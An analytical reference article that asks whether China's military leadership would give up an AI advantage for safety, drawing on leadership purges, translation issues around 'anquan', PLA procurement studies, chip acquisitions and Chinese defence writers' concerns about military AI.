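# Would China's military leadership give up an AI advantage for the sake of safety?

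## The claim, the people who would decide, and how to test it

China and the United States lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and both are building it into their armed forces. Scientists in both countries have warned that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, could one day escape human control. Military analysts have a more immediate worry, that faulty software could pull two nuclear powers into a war neither wanted. The two governments could reduce both dangers by agreeing to limits on AI. People who study China disagree on whether its leaders would accept any limit that required them to give something up.

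The claim is that China's leaders would accept limits on powerful AI, even if those limits weakened their military position, because they fear losing control of the technology. The opposing view is that they would never give up a military advantage over the United States, whatever the danger.

Some evidence supports each view. In January 2025, one of China's seven highest officials warned against unrestrained competition in AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the newsletter of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. But Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* describes how China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are adopting AI to gain a decisive edge over the United States. The PLA calls this "intelligentization", the stage of modernization in which AI shapes how wars are fought.

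Both sides of this debate can quote the same speech by Xi Jinping, China's president and the head of the Communist Party, so quotations alone will not settle the question. Xi gave the speech in April 2025 at a study session on AI that he chaired for the Politburo, the party's top governing body. According to the official report, translated by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, he called for AI to develop in a "beneficial, safe, and fair" direction and also set out what China must do to "win superiority in the field of AI".

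Anyone who proposes limits on AI has to assume an answer to this question. If the claim is right, an American government that offered a deal would find a willing partner. If it is wrong, a treaty would hold back only the side that kept it, and an American slowdown would hand China the lead. Chinese leaders might also give up an advantage only if the Americans gave up theirs and each side could check on the other. In that case, verification deserves more effort than persuasion. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) saw real and growing concern about safety in China, but judged that its leaders worried at least as much about falling further behind the United States. He thought binding agreements on frontier AI were a long shot.

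### Who decides

The phrase "military leadership" is a poor description of China in late 2026 because it suggests a body of generals with a view of its own.

The PLA answers to the Communist Party, not the Chinese state. Xi has reaffirmed Mao Zedong's dictum that "the party controls the gun". In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, Stokes (2024) cited the dictum and the political commissars who serve throughout the force as evidence that the party puts political control above its other aims. The party commands the PLA through the Central Military Commission (CMC). Xi has chaired the CMC since 2012, and its vice chairmen rank below him (AFP, *China promotes Rocket Force general after graft purge*, 2025).

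The CMC has seven seats, one of which was already vacant when the defence ministry announced in October 2025 that the party had expelled nine senior generals. They included He Weidong, a CMC vice chairman, and Miao Hua, who had run the commission's political work department. The two men's removal left the commission with four members, according to CNA's *China names new Central Military Commission vice chair*. Zhang Shengmin, already a member, replaced He Weidong as vice chairman.

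The next removals involved more senior officers. In January 2026 the defence ministry opened an investigation into Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, chief of staff of the Joint Staff Department. Both men lost their posts on the parallel state commission in August, according to Easy Mandarin News' *Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli Expelled from the Party and the Military* (2026). On 21 September the Politburo approved the CMC's reports on the two cases, and both men were expelled from the party and the military, according to Xinhua's official account, *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). The leadership accused them of disloyalty, corruption and dereliction of duty, but did not publish the evidence or the sums involved.

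That left Xi and Zhang Shengmin. On 29 October 2026 the party elected Zhang to the Politburo, where the purges had left the PLA with no representative, according to NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026). The commission still had only these two members when RTP's *China revê critérios de promoção militar para reforçar lealdade política* covered the new rules on officers' promotion that followed the party's October meeting. Zhang, the only general left on the commission, is a career political officer who rose by policing other officers. He ran the PLA's anti-corruption body from 2017 until mid-2026, when Zhang Shuguang replaced him, according to South China Morning Post's *Chinese President Xi Jinping appoints new military anti-corruption chief* (2026).

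A general's opinion of AI therefore matters much less than Xi's. An officer who thought autonomous weapons too dangerous to field, or too useful to trade away, could tell Xi so but could not overrule him. After two years of purges, he also has good reason to say what he thinks Xi wants to hear. CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026) found that acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many senior posts, so many of the officers one level down are hardly secure enough to argue. Generals still matter because Xi presumably learns from them what military AI can do, and because their units would have to carry out any limit he accepted.

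Outsiders cannot observe either view directly. In November 2026 they identified the commanders of the PLA's regional theatres from the insignia and seating at a meeting in Beijing, according to The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026). Analysts who need such clues to identify a commander will learn little about what he thinks of machine autonomy. The party also has trouble finding out what its officers think. A commentary in the PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, conceded that assessing officers' political loyalty remains "difficult" because "two-faced" officers hide their real motives, according to RTP. The public sees Xi's views only through speeches and official summaries of meetings, all of which the party edits before release.

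Reasoning from the party's general character does not help much either. Stokes pointed out that its obsession with control could encourage or discourage the use of AI. Commanders might distrust AI models because nobody can fully explain or predict what the models do, but leaders might prefer a programmable machine to a human subordinate. He concluded that it was "not yet clear" how far the PLA's leaders and commanders would embrace AI or avoid it. Xi has since removed two of China's top generals, whom the party accused of disloyalty, and the removals seem to strengthen both impulses.

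### One word for safety and security

A second obstacle is that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". In *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, proposes separating the two by the direction of harm. Safety concerns harm that a system does to the people and things around it, while security concerns harm to the system from threats in its surroundings. A car's vision software can be unsafe because it works badly in rain, even with no attacker, and insecure because a hacker can tamper with it. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, English readers could see that its priorities had shifted, but in Chinese both names use *anquan*. Zhao wants engineers to use a different term, *anbao*, for security, but he would keep the established names of laws and standards, so official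 texts will stay ambiguous for the foreseeable future.

The sentence that has caused the most trouble comes from the party's Third Plenum of July 2024, a meeting that set economic and social policy for the following years. In the party's own English version, the leadership called on China to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translated it more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." The word translated as "safety", *anquan*, can also mean security. If the party meant safety, it wants inspectors who can stop a dangerous model, and they might one day slow Chinese AI down. If it meant security, it wants to guard Chinese AI against hackers and foreign interference, which would not reduce China's capability and might increase it.

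Sheehan interpreted the sentence as referring to safety, mainly because of where it appears. It is in a subsection on public security, after food and drug safety and biological hazards, in a passage that also covers disaster relief. This context suggests a concern with large accidents. He ruled out censorship because the party dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. But the clause just before the sentence concerns cybersecurity, and later commentaries emphasized different concerns. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, while an article in the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models. Sheehan concluded that the party had large-scale threats to the public in mind but had not made clear which ones.

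The plenum's sentence doesn't mention rogue AI, although a December 2024 opinion article in The Diplomat said the plenum had ranked it among the gravest threats to China's future. *Anquan* sometimes, but not always, means the party's control over information. *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025), for example, pointed to AI standards from China's internet regulator as a case where the state's idea of safety would look unsafe in a freer society. For years, senior leaders also repeated that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" in contexts where Sheehan thinks they meant national control over the technology, not the behaviour of the models. The meaning therefore has to be judged from the context of each text, and a text that leaves it unclear is not evidence for or against the claim.

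### Whose risk, and what kind of restraint

Even an official who plainly means safety may be talking about either of two quite different dangers.

Suppose the PLA fields an autonomous weapon, meaning one that selects and attacks targets without further human action. The weapon, a drone, mistakes a Chinese patrol boat for an enemy vessel and sinks it. This is *private risk*, harm from a faulty AI system that falls mainly on the side using it. Now suppose that Chinese software for sorting radar and satellite data falsely reports an American missile launch, and commanders with a few minutes to decide fire back. People die in both countries. This is *shared risk*, harm that falls on both rivals whoever causes it. Loss of control over a very capable AI would be another example.

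An army has its own reasons to reduce private risk and doesn't need a treaty to do so. It can test a drone longer or redesign it, which may well produce a better weapon. So a Chinese officer who complains in print that military AI is unreliable may be asking for more AI, not less. When a risk is shared, however, one side's care removes only part of it. The PLA could perfect its own warning software and still suffer a nuclear exchange that began with an American error. Each side therefore has a reason to care how the other builds its systems, and perhaps to offer something in return for better behaviour. Sheehan recalled that during the Cold War the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for preventing accidental nuclear detonations, because the United States was safer if its rival had it. He knew of no equivalent for AI.

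The same weapon can create both kinds of risk, so the labels apply to the harm rather than the weapon. A drone that sinks a Chinese boat could also sink an American one in a crisis off Taiwan. Stokes listed simple malfunction and unintended escalation among the dangers of autonomous craft.

Restraint also comes in three kinds. *Costless restraint* means giving up something one does not want, cannot build or would not trust. An example would be the PLA promising not to field the drone because Chinese engineers could not get it to work, or because commanders would never trust it. *Reciprocal restraint* would mean giving up a drone that worked and that the PLA wanted, on condition that the Americans gave up theirs. *Unilateral restraint* would mean giving up that working drone whatever the Americans did.

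A government that would never give up an advantage can still sign away things that give it none, and gain some goodwill by doing so. Examples of this, however many there are, can't show whether China's military leadership would give up an AI advantage for safety. Only cases in which China had something to lose can test that claim. In its strong form, the claim predicts that China would hold back on its own, and in a more modest form, that it would hold back if others did too.

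We sort the cases by four questions: whether an advantage was within reach, whether China gave it up, whether safety was the reason, and whether the rival had to do the same. We devised this scheme for this reference, and it is not a standard one in the study of arms control.

| Advantage within reach? | Given up? | Safety the reason? | Rival had to do the same? | What the case amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
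| No | Yes, on paper | Any answer | Any answer | Costless restraint; evidence for neither side |
| Yes | No | – | – | No restraint; some support for the denial |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes or no | Real restraint for another motive, such as money or reputation |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Reciprocal restraint for safety; support for the modest claim |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unilateral restraint for safety; support for the strong claim |

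The first and third questions are the hard ones. Judging whether an advantage was within reach means estimating what China could have built had it tried, and such estimates are often imprecise. Motives are even harder to establish, since governments rarely have just one and tend to announce the most flattering. A practical approach is to ask what else would explain the same act. If a weapon was also expensive, or if refusing to sign an agreement would have left China isolated, safety may have had little to do with the decision.

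The second row also needs careful interpretation, because a refusal shows only that Chinese leaders turned down particular terms at a particular time. They may have thought those terms unfair or impossible to verify, and might have accepted others. Also, giving up a minor weapon does not show that a state would give up the lead in a technology it expects to decide future wars.

### What each kind of evidence can show

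Speeches are the most plentiful evidence and the easiest to produce. They can show what leaders want others to believe, and a change in wording can mark a change in priorities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* notes that the official report of Xi's April 2025 session was the first government text to mention "unprecedented risks and challenges" from AI, and that it went further than earlier high-level texts in naming specific mechanisms, such as early warning and emergency response. But speeches can't show what a speaker would give up for safety. A leader can warn at Davos about unrestrained competition without giving up anything, and a country that believes it is behind has an obvious interest in slowing the race.

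Newspaper and journal articles by PLA authors carry more technical detail. They show which faults officers have noticed and which arguments editors will print. But the people who write them do not make the decision, and they may be seeking funding or repeating what their superiors want said. The same caution applies to civilian experts. When an influential Chinese standards body issued its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) treated it as a comprehensive account of how technical experts and policy advisers in China understand AI risks. The decision would still rest with Xi and the CMC, whose views may differ.

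Purchases cost money, which makes them harder to fake than words. A contract for drone-swarm software is good evidence that somebody in the PLA wanted it, but it does not show whether the software works or ever reached a combat unit. Stokes found little public information on which AI systems the PLA had fielded, and he noted that software does not show up in satellite pictures as ships and missiles do. Outsiders also cannot tell how autonomous an uncrewed aircraft is by looking at it. The purges have fallen heavily on the departments that develop military equipment, according to RTP, so some contracts may reflect kickbacks more than strategy. The largest gap is that procurement records contain only what the PLA bought, so a system that it turned down for being too dangerous would leave no trace in them.

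Treaties bear most directly on the question, because a state that signs one publicly accepts an obligation, and the text specifies what its rival must do in return. But a signature does not prove that the state wanted what it renounced, and without verification it does not prove that the state has kept its word. Some agreements also contain no obligations. In November 2023 China joined the United States, the European Union and others in signing the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of frontier AI from a summit in Britain. Sheehan observed that the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, and that Chinese officials had often said they feared being excluded from international rule-making on AI. The case fails the second of the four questions because China had given nothing up.

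## What the PLA wants AI for and what it is buying

Any limit on military AI would require the PLA to restrain work its leaders have told it to do. The government's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". In his October 2022 report to the party congress, Xi called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat capabilities. In its proposals for the current five-year plan (2026–2030), the party told the PLA to pursue mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together.

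Those three words are the PLA's names for stages of modernization. A mechanized navy has modern ships. An informatized navy connects its ships to aircraft and satellites, so a captain can see vessels beyond the range of his ship's radar. In an intelligentized navy, software would sort through all the sensor data, pick out the vessel that matters and suggest what to do about it. The stages overlap in practice, because the software is useless without the networks and data of the stage before. Much of what the PLA buys as AI is therefore for storing and preparing data, such as tools for cleaning up sonar recordings.

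Officers learn about this kind of war from the *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook that the PLA's National Defense University revised in 2020. *In Their Own Words*, the China Aerospace Studies Institute's series of translated Chinese military texts, describes it as a capstone document on China's current strategy, though it is a textbook and not an order. Changes between editions show what the heads of military education want officers to know, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*. Mayer's short commentary, *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (2025), argued that the 2020 edition made intelligentized warfare the main model of future conflict. Mayer also thought the edition treated AI as a way to speed up decisions at the top rather than to give junior commanders more freedom. He is a doctoral student in business administration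 and quotes little of the textbook, so his second point needs support from elsewhere.

The PLA wants AI because of how it plans to win wars. It aims to paralyse an enemy by striking the points that hold its forces together, such as communication networks, sensors and command systems. Chinese theorists call this system destruction warfare. Under a second concept, multi-domain precision warfare, AI helps find those points (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026, *China's Military AI Wish List*). Satellites, ships and drones collect data, and software merges it and identifies which radar or relay the enemy depends on. Missiles, jammers or hackers then attack that target before the enemy can move or replace it. People can also merge and analyse the data, but slowly, and a target that moves every hour may be gone by the time they finish.

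Chinese writers also hope for what they call "overtaking on the curve". A military that trails in submarines or combat experience might pass its rival when the technology of war changes, as a trailing car can sometimes pass at a bend. McFaul and Bresnick write in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that China's civilian and military leaders think AI might help the PLA narrow the gap with American forces or even surpass them. If so, agreeing to give up AI for sensing and command would mean losing a possible way to catch up.

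### Nine thousand requests for bids

Procurement shows better than doctrine what PLA units want enough to pay for. Probasco and her co-authors at CSET collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They identified these in a larger set of procurement documents using keyword searches and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. They defined AI-related broadly, counting any document that might involve AI software, hardware that could carry such software, or the collection and labelling of data, but they excluded medical systems. The model translated each document, and the researchers read a large subset alongside the Chinese originals.

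They set aside most requests for robots, autonomous vehicles, chips and satellites for later papers. The remaining requests concerned how the PLA gathers and shares information, makes decisions and picks targets. The figure of 9,000 covers the whole collection, including requests for smart factories and virtual-reality equipment, so not all 9,000 were attempts to buy weapons.

One prominent group of requests was for decision support systems, which sort information and recommend actions to a commander, who still decides. Some of these systems would serve the highest levels of command. PLA units asked for tools that would combine news, social media and business data to forecast social unrest, political tension and natural disasters. Other requests were for systems to be used closer to the battlefield. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles,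 and another wanted a "collaborative tactical cloud" for sharing reconnaissance and fire support.

The forecasting tools may add more to the risk of accidental war than the drones do, though they look less alarming. Suppose the United States sends an aircraft carrier towards Taiwan as a warning, and on the same day an American senator makes a belligerent speech. Software that learned about politics from public text might report that the United States is preparing to attack. Probasco and colleagues warn that overreliance on such systems could cause miscalculation and escalation, and that Washington may need new ways to signal its intentions. Both countries would share this risk, and Chinese engineers could not remove it by careful testing, because there is no record of past wars between nuclear-armed China and the United States to test the software against.

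Requests about targeting came from every domain. American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing it (locating and identifying it), tracking it, choosing a weapon and a moment, engaging it, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's requests concerned the first three steps, and a few concerned damage assessment. The study describes few requests that would let software decide whether to fire, although those for torpedoes that home in better and missiles that can distinguish a target from background clutter come close.

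The PLA showed a persistent interest in monitoring the sea. American submarines tend to be harder to detect than Chinese ones and could play a large part in a war over Taiwan. PLA units asked for software to recognize submarines from sonar data and to build three-dimensional images of small objects underwater. They also wanted to map ocean noise, as well as salinity and temperature, which affect how sound travels. Once software has learned what a stretch of ocean normally sounds like, a submarine may stand out. Oceanographers and fishing fleets could use much of the same data, but the researchers assumed a military purpose because the PLA was the customer.

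The requests about space are harder to interpret. Some were for algorithms to work out a satellite's orbit or the direction it faces, which would help an attacker. But these documents were short, "algorithm" might have meant ordinary orbital mechanics rather than AI, and the Chinese term for "target detection" can also mean detecting any object.

Other requests were for tools to influence the enemy's thinking. A paper published by Japan's Ministry of Defense reports that Chinese thinkers regard direct control of the enemy's will as the core of intelligentized warfare. In line with that idea, the PLA requested an "intelligent deepfake system" that would gather video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages into a sample library, swap faces in videos and generate artificial scenes with sound. Another request was for portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet, so the intended audience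 was not always foreign. The PLA also asked for a deepfake detector made up of four different models to protect itself.

Most of the requests had relatively small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting, trying many things quickly without expecting each one to succeed. It advertises openly because it wants bids from commercial companies that have not worked for the military before. But many of the requests require bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shuts out the newest start-ups.

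The collection includes only public documents, so it contains no classified requests, and the researchers found no major weapons systems in it. It also leaves out whatever the PLA orders privately from its established contractors, which could well include its most dangerous AI. The researchers did not count requests by type, because many gave too little detail or mixed several tasks, so the study can't show whether the PLA wants submarine detection more than deepfakes, for example. The documents are no longer on the internet, and the researchers left out citations to them because they are sensitive. Other scholars must ask CSET for the sources to check a quotation.

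### Did anyone ask for brakes?

If PLA commanders feared losing control of AI, one might expect them to pay for tests that try to fool a system, software that flags uncertain results, or a switch that lets an operator take over. Probasco and colleagues describe no request for a human override, but they do report demands for accuracy. One requirement for facial recognition cameras allowed fewer than one "erroneous capture" in ten million, and the contractor for the deepfake detector also had to supply three datasets for measuring performance.

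An earlier CSET study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), contains more examples. It examined the companies and universities that win PLA contracts, using 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from the same two years. Beijing Jiaotong University won a contract for software to analyse uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, and for an environment to verify the results. Tsinghua University won one for adversarial virtual targets for drones, which might help engineers find out what fools a drone's targeting system. A subsidiary of the state aerospace company CASC won a contract to develop measures for verifying sensor performance on its Rainbow-4 drone.

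So someone in the PLA pays for testing, but these two studies can't show how much. McFaul and colleagues included "human in the loop", "explainability" and "traceability" in the search terms for the supplier study but did not report how many notices contained them.

The missing override is weak evidence of recklessness, because the researchers were studying which capabilities the PLA wanted and who supplied them, and had no reason to report every clause of a technical specification. A decision support system also leaves the decision to a human, at least on paper, since it only makes recommendations. But the contracts for testing are no stronger evidence of restraint, since they address private risk and did not require the PLA to give anything up.

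### Who supplies it

China's large state-owned defence companies still dominate the supply of military AI by value. Among the suppliers that McFaul and colleagues examined closely, state-owned enterprises won contracts worth $242.9 million, an average of $747,340 each. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), which makes radars and command systems, won 90 contracts, more than any other state-owned company.

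Newer civilian companies, however, were more numerous. Of the 338 suppliers that won at least two contracts, 243 did not describe themselves as state-owned. Two-thirds of these companies were founded after 2010, and they won 764 contracts worth an average of $170,048 each. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, has close ties to the speech-recognition company iFlytek and won 20 contracts, including one for a decision support system. The researchers relied on companies' descriptions of themselves, and they think many of these firms almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

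The sums were small compared with China's military spending, which is estimated at several hundred billion dollars a year. The 2,090 notices that gave a value totaled $535.5 million over two years, or about $256,000 per contract. The number of awards rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. The study covers only public contracts, so we can't tell from it what share of the PLA's AI budget they represent.

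The variety of suppliers would make any future agreement on military AI harder to verify. The 1,560 organizations that won at least one contract included universities with no well-known military links. To check China's compliance, inspectors would need Beijing's permission to look beyond a dozen arms factories and inside hundreds of ordinary software companies, whose civilian and military products may share most of their code.

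### Commercial models and American chips

The PLA gets the best language models from Chinese companies and does not appear to be training them itself. McFaul and Bresnick reviewed three years of procurement documents and found requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In August 2025 a PLA unit asked for a system built on a DeepSeek model that would translate, answer questions, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of uncrewed vehicles. A unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training range that could work with DeepSeek and other large models and would include an "intelligent attack" function.

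The PLA seems to favour DeepSeek's models. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months in 2025 called for tools based on them, and that private companies won most of the contracts. A Reuters investigation, carried by The Jerusalem Post in October 2025, found a dozen such tenders and only one that named Alibaba's Qwen. Reuters could not verify all the tenders in the Jamestown study. Even dozens of tenders is a small number for a procurement platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day.

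Accounts of actual use from officers or engineers would be stronger evidence, and some exist. A senior designer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek in aeronautical research. But he works for a state contractor, and airframe research is very different from command in battle. Claims about command need more caution. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the claim, and the two numbers are suspiciously neat. Even if the claim is true, speed doesn't show that the assessments were good. Some PLA specialists doubt that these models are reliable, even as their colleagues promote them.

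PLA units also want American chips to run the models. In September 2022 the United States banned exports to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, which developers use to train and run large AI models. Yet in May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s to support research with DeepSeek and Qwen models. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records and traced a network of 374 companies behind the purchases. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* reports that PLA units and academies sought specific chips 540 times between 2019 and 2025. Nearly half of those requests were for the A100 or the A800, another Nvidia chip that the United States now restricts. According to WireScreen, which published Costello's report, the controls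 caused shortages and failed tenders but did not cut off the PLA's supply.

Nvidia dismisses the purchases as too small to matter. Its spokesman told the New York Times that advanced AI systems usually need at least a hundred thousand chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls*. Nvidia has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is right that sixteen H100s could never train a leading model. They are enough, however, to run the fairly small models that the laboratory named, and a military can do a great deal with models that others have trained.

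The PLA is also moving toward Chinese hardware, but the change is incomplete. Many PLA requests now require domestic technology, and Shanxi 100 Trust, which won one of the biggest DeepSeek contracts, builds its systems mainly on Huawei chips. In two years of patent filings, however, Reuters found 35 applications by military-linked academics that mentioned Nvidia's A100, and 15 from the same institutions that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips.

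Because the PLA relies on commercial models, a limit on China's most capable civilian models would also limit the PLA. Xi would have to weigh the military disadvantages of such a limit even if the agreement imposing it never mentioned weapons. A promise by the PLA to stop developing advanced models would constrain it little if it could adopt DeepSeek's next release.

### What has reached the troops

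There is much less evidence of working equipment than of demand. In February 2025 the state arms company Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that runs on DeepSeek's technology and can carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 kilometres an hour, according to The Jerusalem Post. The unveiling does not establish that any army unit uses the vehicle. In November 2024 the PLA advertised for robot dogs that would scout in groups and clear explosives, but Reuters could not determine whether any were delivered. The PLA had already used armed robot dogs in drills, according to images in state media.

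The TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone, is the clearest case of a civilian company's product in PLA service. McFaul and colleagues report that Sichuan Tengden, founded in 2016, sold the drone to the PLA Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. Those flights do not show how autonomous the drone is.

Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, concluded that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces, because there is no systematic and reliable information. She could observe AI in areas such as uncrewed systems. Even PLA researchers described the more ambitious "command brain", an AI system at the centre of battlefield command, as distant, and they lacked the trustworthy data and skilled people to build it.

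### Software instead of doubtful officers

Many armies want software that helps commanders make decisions. Probasco and colleagues argue that the PLA also wants it to make up for weaknesses its leaders see in the officer corps. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so few of its serving officers have made decisions in combat. AI-driven simulations could give them practice, and Nouwens notes that the simulations would also produce data for an eventual command brain.

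The second worry is loyalty. Nouwens suggested in October 2025 that if corruption continued at the top of the PLA, its leadership might turn to AI-enabled command to bypass potentially disloyal officers. Since then Xi has removed most of the remaining generals on the CMC. A system that collects reports directly from sensors would give him battlefield information that no general had altered. It could also record its recommendations, so that an officer who did something else would have to explain why.

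The PLA is already trying to buy software to monitor people. Some requests in the CSET collection were for tools to scan the social media posts of thousands of people, detect online gambling and visits to risky websites, and score "personnel" by the danger they posed. The researchers could not tell whether the targets were soldiers or civilians, but a security officer would look for gambling debts and visits to risky websites when checking whether a colleague might be open to blackmail.

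This motive makes a reciprocal deal harder. If both countries agreed to keep AI out of high-level command, an American president who broadly trusted his generals would lose some speed. Xi would lose that speed and also a means of supervising generals he does not trust, so he might ask for something extra in return.

Distrust should push Xi only so far towards automation, because to rely on a command system he would need to trust the engineers who built it, the officers who supplied its data and the departments that bought it, some of which his purges have hit hard. Nouwens lists political risk among the obstacles to AI in command, alongside bias and unreliability. A leader who wants to approve every important decision may also dislike weapons that act without his approval. He could then accept a ban on fully autonomous attack without giving up much, while refusing any limit on the software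 that informs him. An American negotiator would need to know which of these limits China was offering to accept.

### Prototypes and dangerous use

These purchases don't show that the PLA is rushing ahead whatever the danger. An army that doesn't know whether AI can reliably identify a submarine has to build something and test it. A cautious army could sign a six-month contract for a prototype and still reject the result. The United States also buys prototypes from start-ups, through its Defense Innovation Unit, and the CSET researchers want it to run more experiments of this kind.

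The procurement documents don't cover the decisions that would show how much danger the PLA accepts. They don't show what error rate it tolerates before a system goes into service, who may authorize a drone to fire, or whether a commander can overrule the software when communications fail. Continuing to use a targeting system after it attacked friendly forces would be strong evidence of recklessness, and withdrawing a working system for fear that it might start a war by accident would be strong evidence of caution, but the public record contains no case of either.

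The purchases show that the PLA wants an AI advantage in detecting ships, merging data and supporting commanders, and that Chinese companies may be able to deliver it. The PLA would therefore lose something by promising to stop. But no one had offered China a deal under which both armies would give up such systems, so the PLA's continued purchases don't show whether it would have accepted one.

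## What PLA writers warn of

Procurement records show what the PLA wants from AI. Its officers, and the engineers and academics who study the same problems, have published a good deal about what they distrust in it. They worry about weapons that fire on the wrong people, software that nobody can explain and wars that begin by mistake. Whether these worries could lead China to hold back depends on whether the writers want the PLA to stop building a system, delay it, test it for longer or build a better one. The PLA would lose an advantage by stopping and might lose one by delaying, but longer tests and better engineering would probably make it stronger.

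### Doubts in the defence journals

For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) searched China's main academic database for articles from 2020 to 2022 that paired AI with words such as "weapon", "deterrence" and "strategic stability". He read 130 relevant articles in full and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or fielding military AI. People affiliated with the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59, defence-industry engineers and researchers wrote 16, and academics at civilian universities wrote 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation.

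These authors were enthusiastic about AI. They expected it to speed up decisions and make strikes more precise, and many thought it could help the PLA overtake the American military, which most believed was ahead. But they didn't trust the AI they had. Several complained that machine learning is a "black box" because a neural network may label a ship hostile without a reason an officer could check. Others wrote that AI could not distinguish combatants from civilians, or that an enemy could feed it inputs designed to cause errors.

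Many of these warnings concern private risk, which falls mainly on the side using the system. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy reported that some military data was still written on paper and seldom digitized, so the rest of the armed forces could not use it to train their software. Other authors pointed out that China had little data from real combat and that exercises are a poor substitute. A targeting system trained on exercises might behave differently in battle and fire on Chinese troops. The authors also worried about civilian deaths, which are harder to classify because the victims may belong to neither side.

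Most of the writers Bresnick cites also saw a shared risk. They thought new military technology could weaken strategic stability, the condition in which neither nuclear power has a reason to strike first. Some feared that biased algorithms would raise false alarms, or that unreliable weapons would make war between great powers more likely. At least one warned against using unexplainable AI in nuclear command or early warning. Others feared that cyberattacks on nuclear forces could set off a crisis.

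The authors had far more to say about fixing the technical problems than about preventing a war. These are some of the remedies that Bresnick records:

| Problem | Remedies the authors proposed |
|---|---|
| Too little combat data for training | Simulated data, methods that learn from few examples, help from commercial data companies |
| Enemies who corrupt data or break into networks | "Zero-trust" security, which treats every user and device as suspect; software that finds weak points |
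| Poor sensors, especially under water | State funding for the sensor industry; large numbers of sensors to make up for their quality |
| Jammed or slow links to drones | Better networks, or drones that depend less on human operators |
| Weak standards for testing | Shared standards, standard datasets, dedicated test sites |

All these remedies would give the PLA better equipment. Making drones less dependent on their operators could also make an accidental war more likely. Such a drone will keep working when the enemy jams its radio link, but the operator can't call it back if a crisis ends while it is in the air.

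Bresnick found at least one expert who urged caution in applying military AI, and at least one article that argued the PLA should restrict its deployment because people might not be able to control it. That comes closer to restraint than anything in the table, but Bresnick doesn't say which systems the restrictions would cover. He was studying technical obstacles, so his report doesn't fully cover the PLA writers' views on arms control. He found that they generally still favoured developing AI weapons because they saw them as the PLA's best chance of winning a future war.

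A study from Lancaster University, *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, found much less doubt. It covers 140 articles published between 1988 and 2022 with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. The great majority called for China to adopt military AI urgently. Some writers acknowledged problems with safety and reliability but still considered military AI a "necessary" option for armies everywhere.

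Li Hao and Du Yanbo gave a rare warning that reforms based on a vague idea of AI and a great deal of imagination could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the PLA. They worried that hasty adoption would waste effort and make the PLA weaker. That is a sensible reason to delay, but only until the technology is ready.

The two studies differ partly because they chose their articles differently. Bresnick searched for "strategic stability", which will find people who write about nuclear war, and then concentrated on articles about obstacles. The Lancaster study looked for "intelligent" and "military" in titles, a search that will find enthusiasts, as it acknowledges. Neither sample can show what share of Chinese defence experts would favour restraint.

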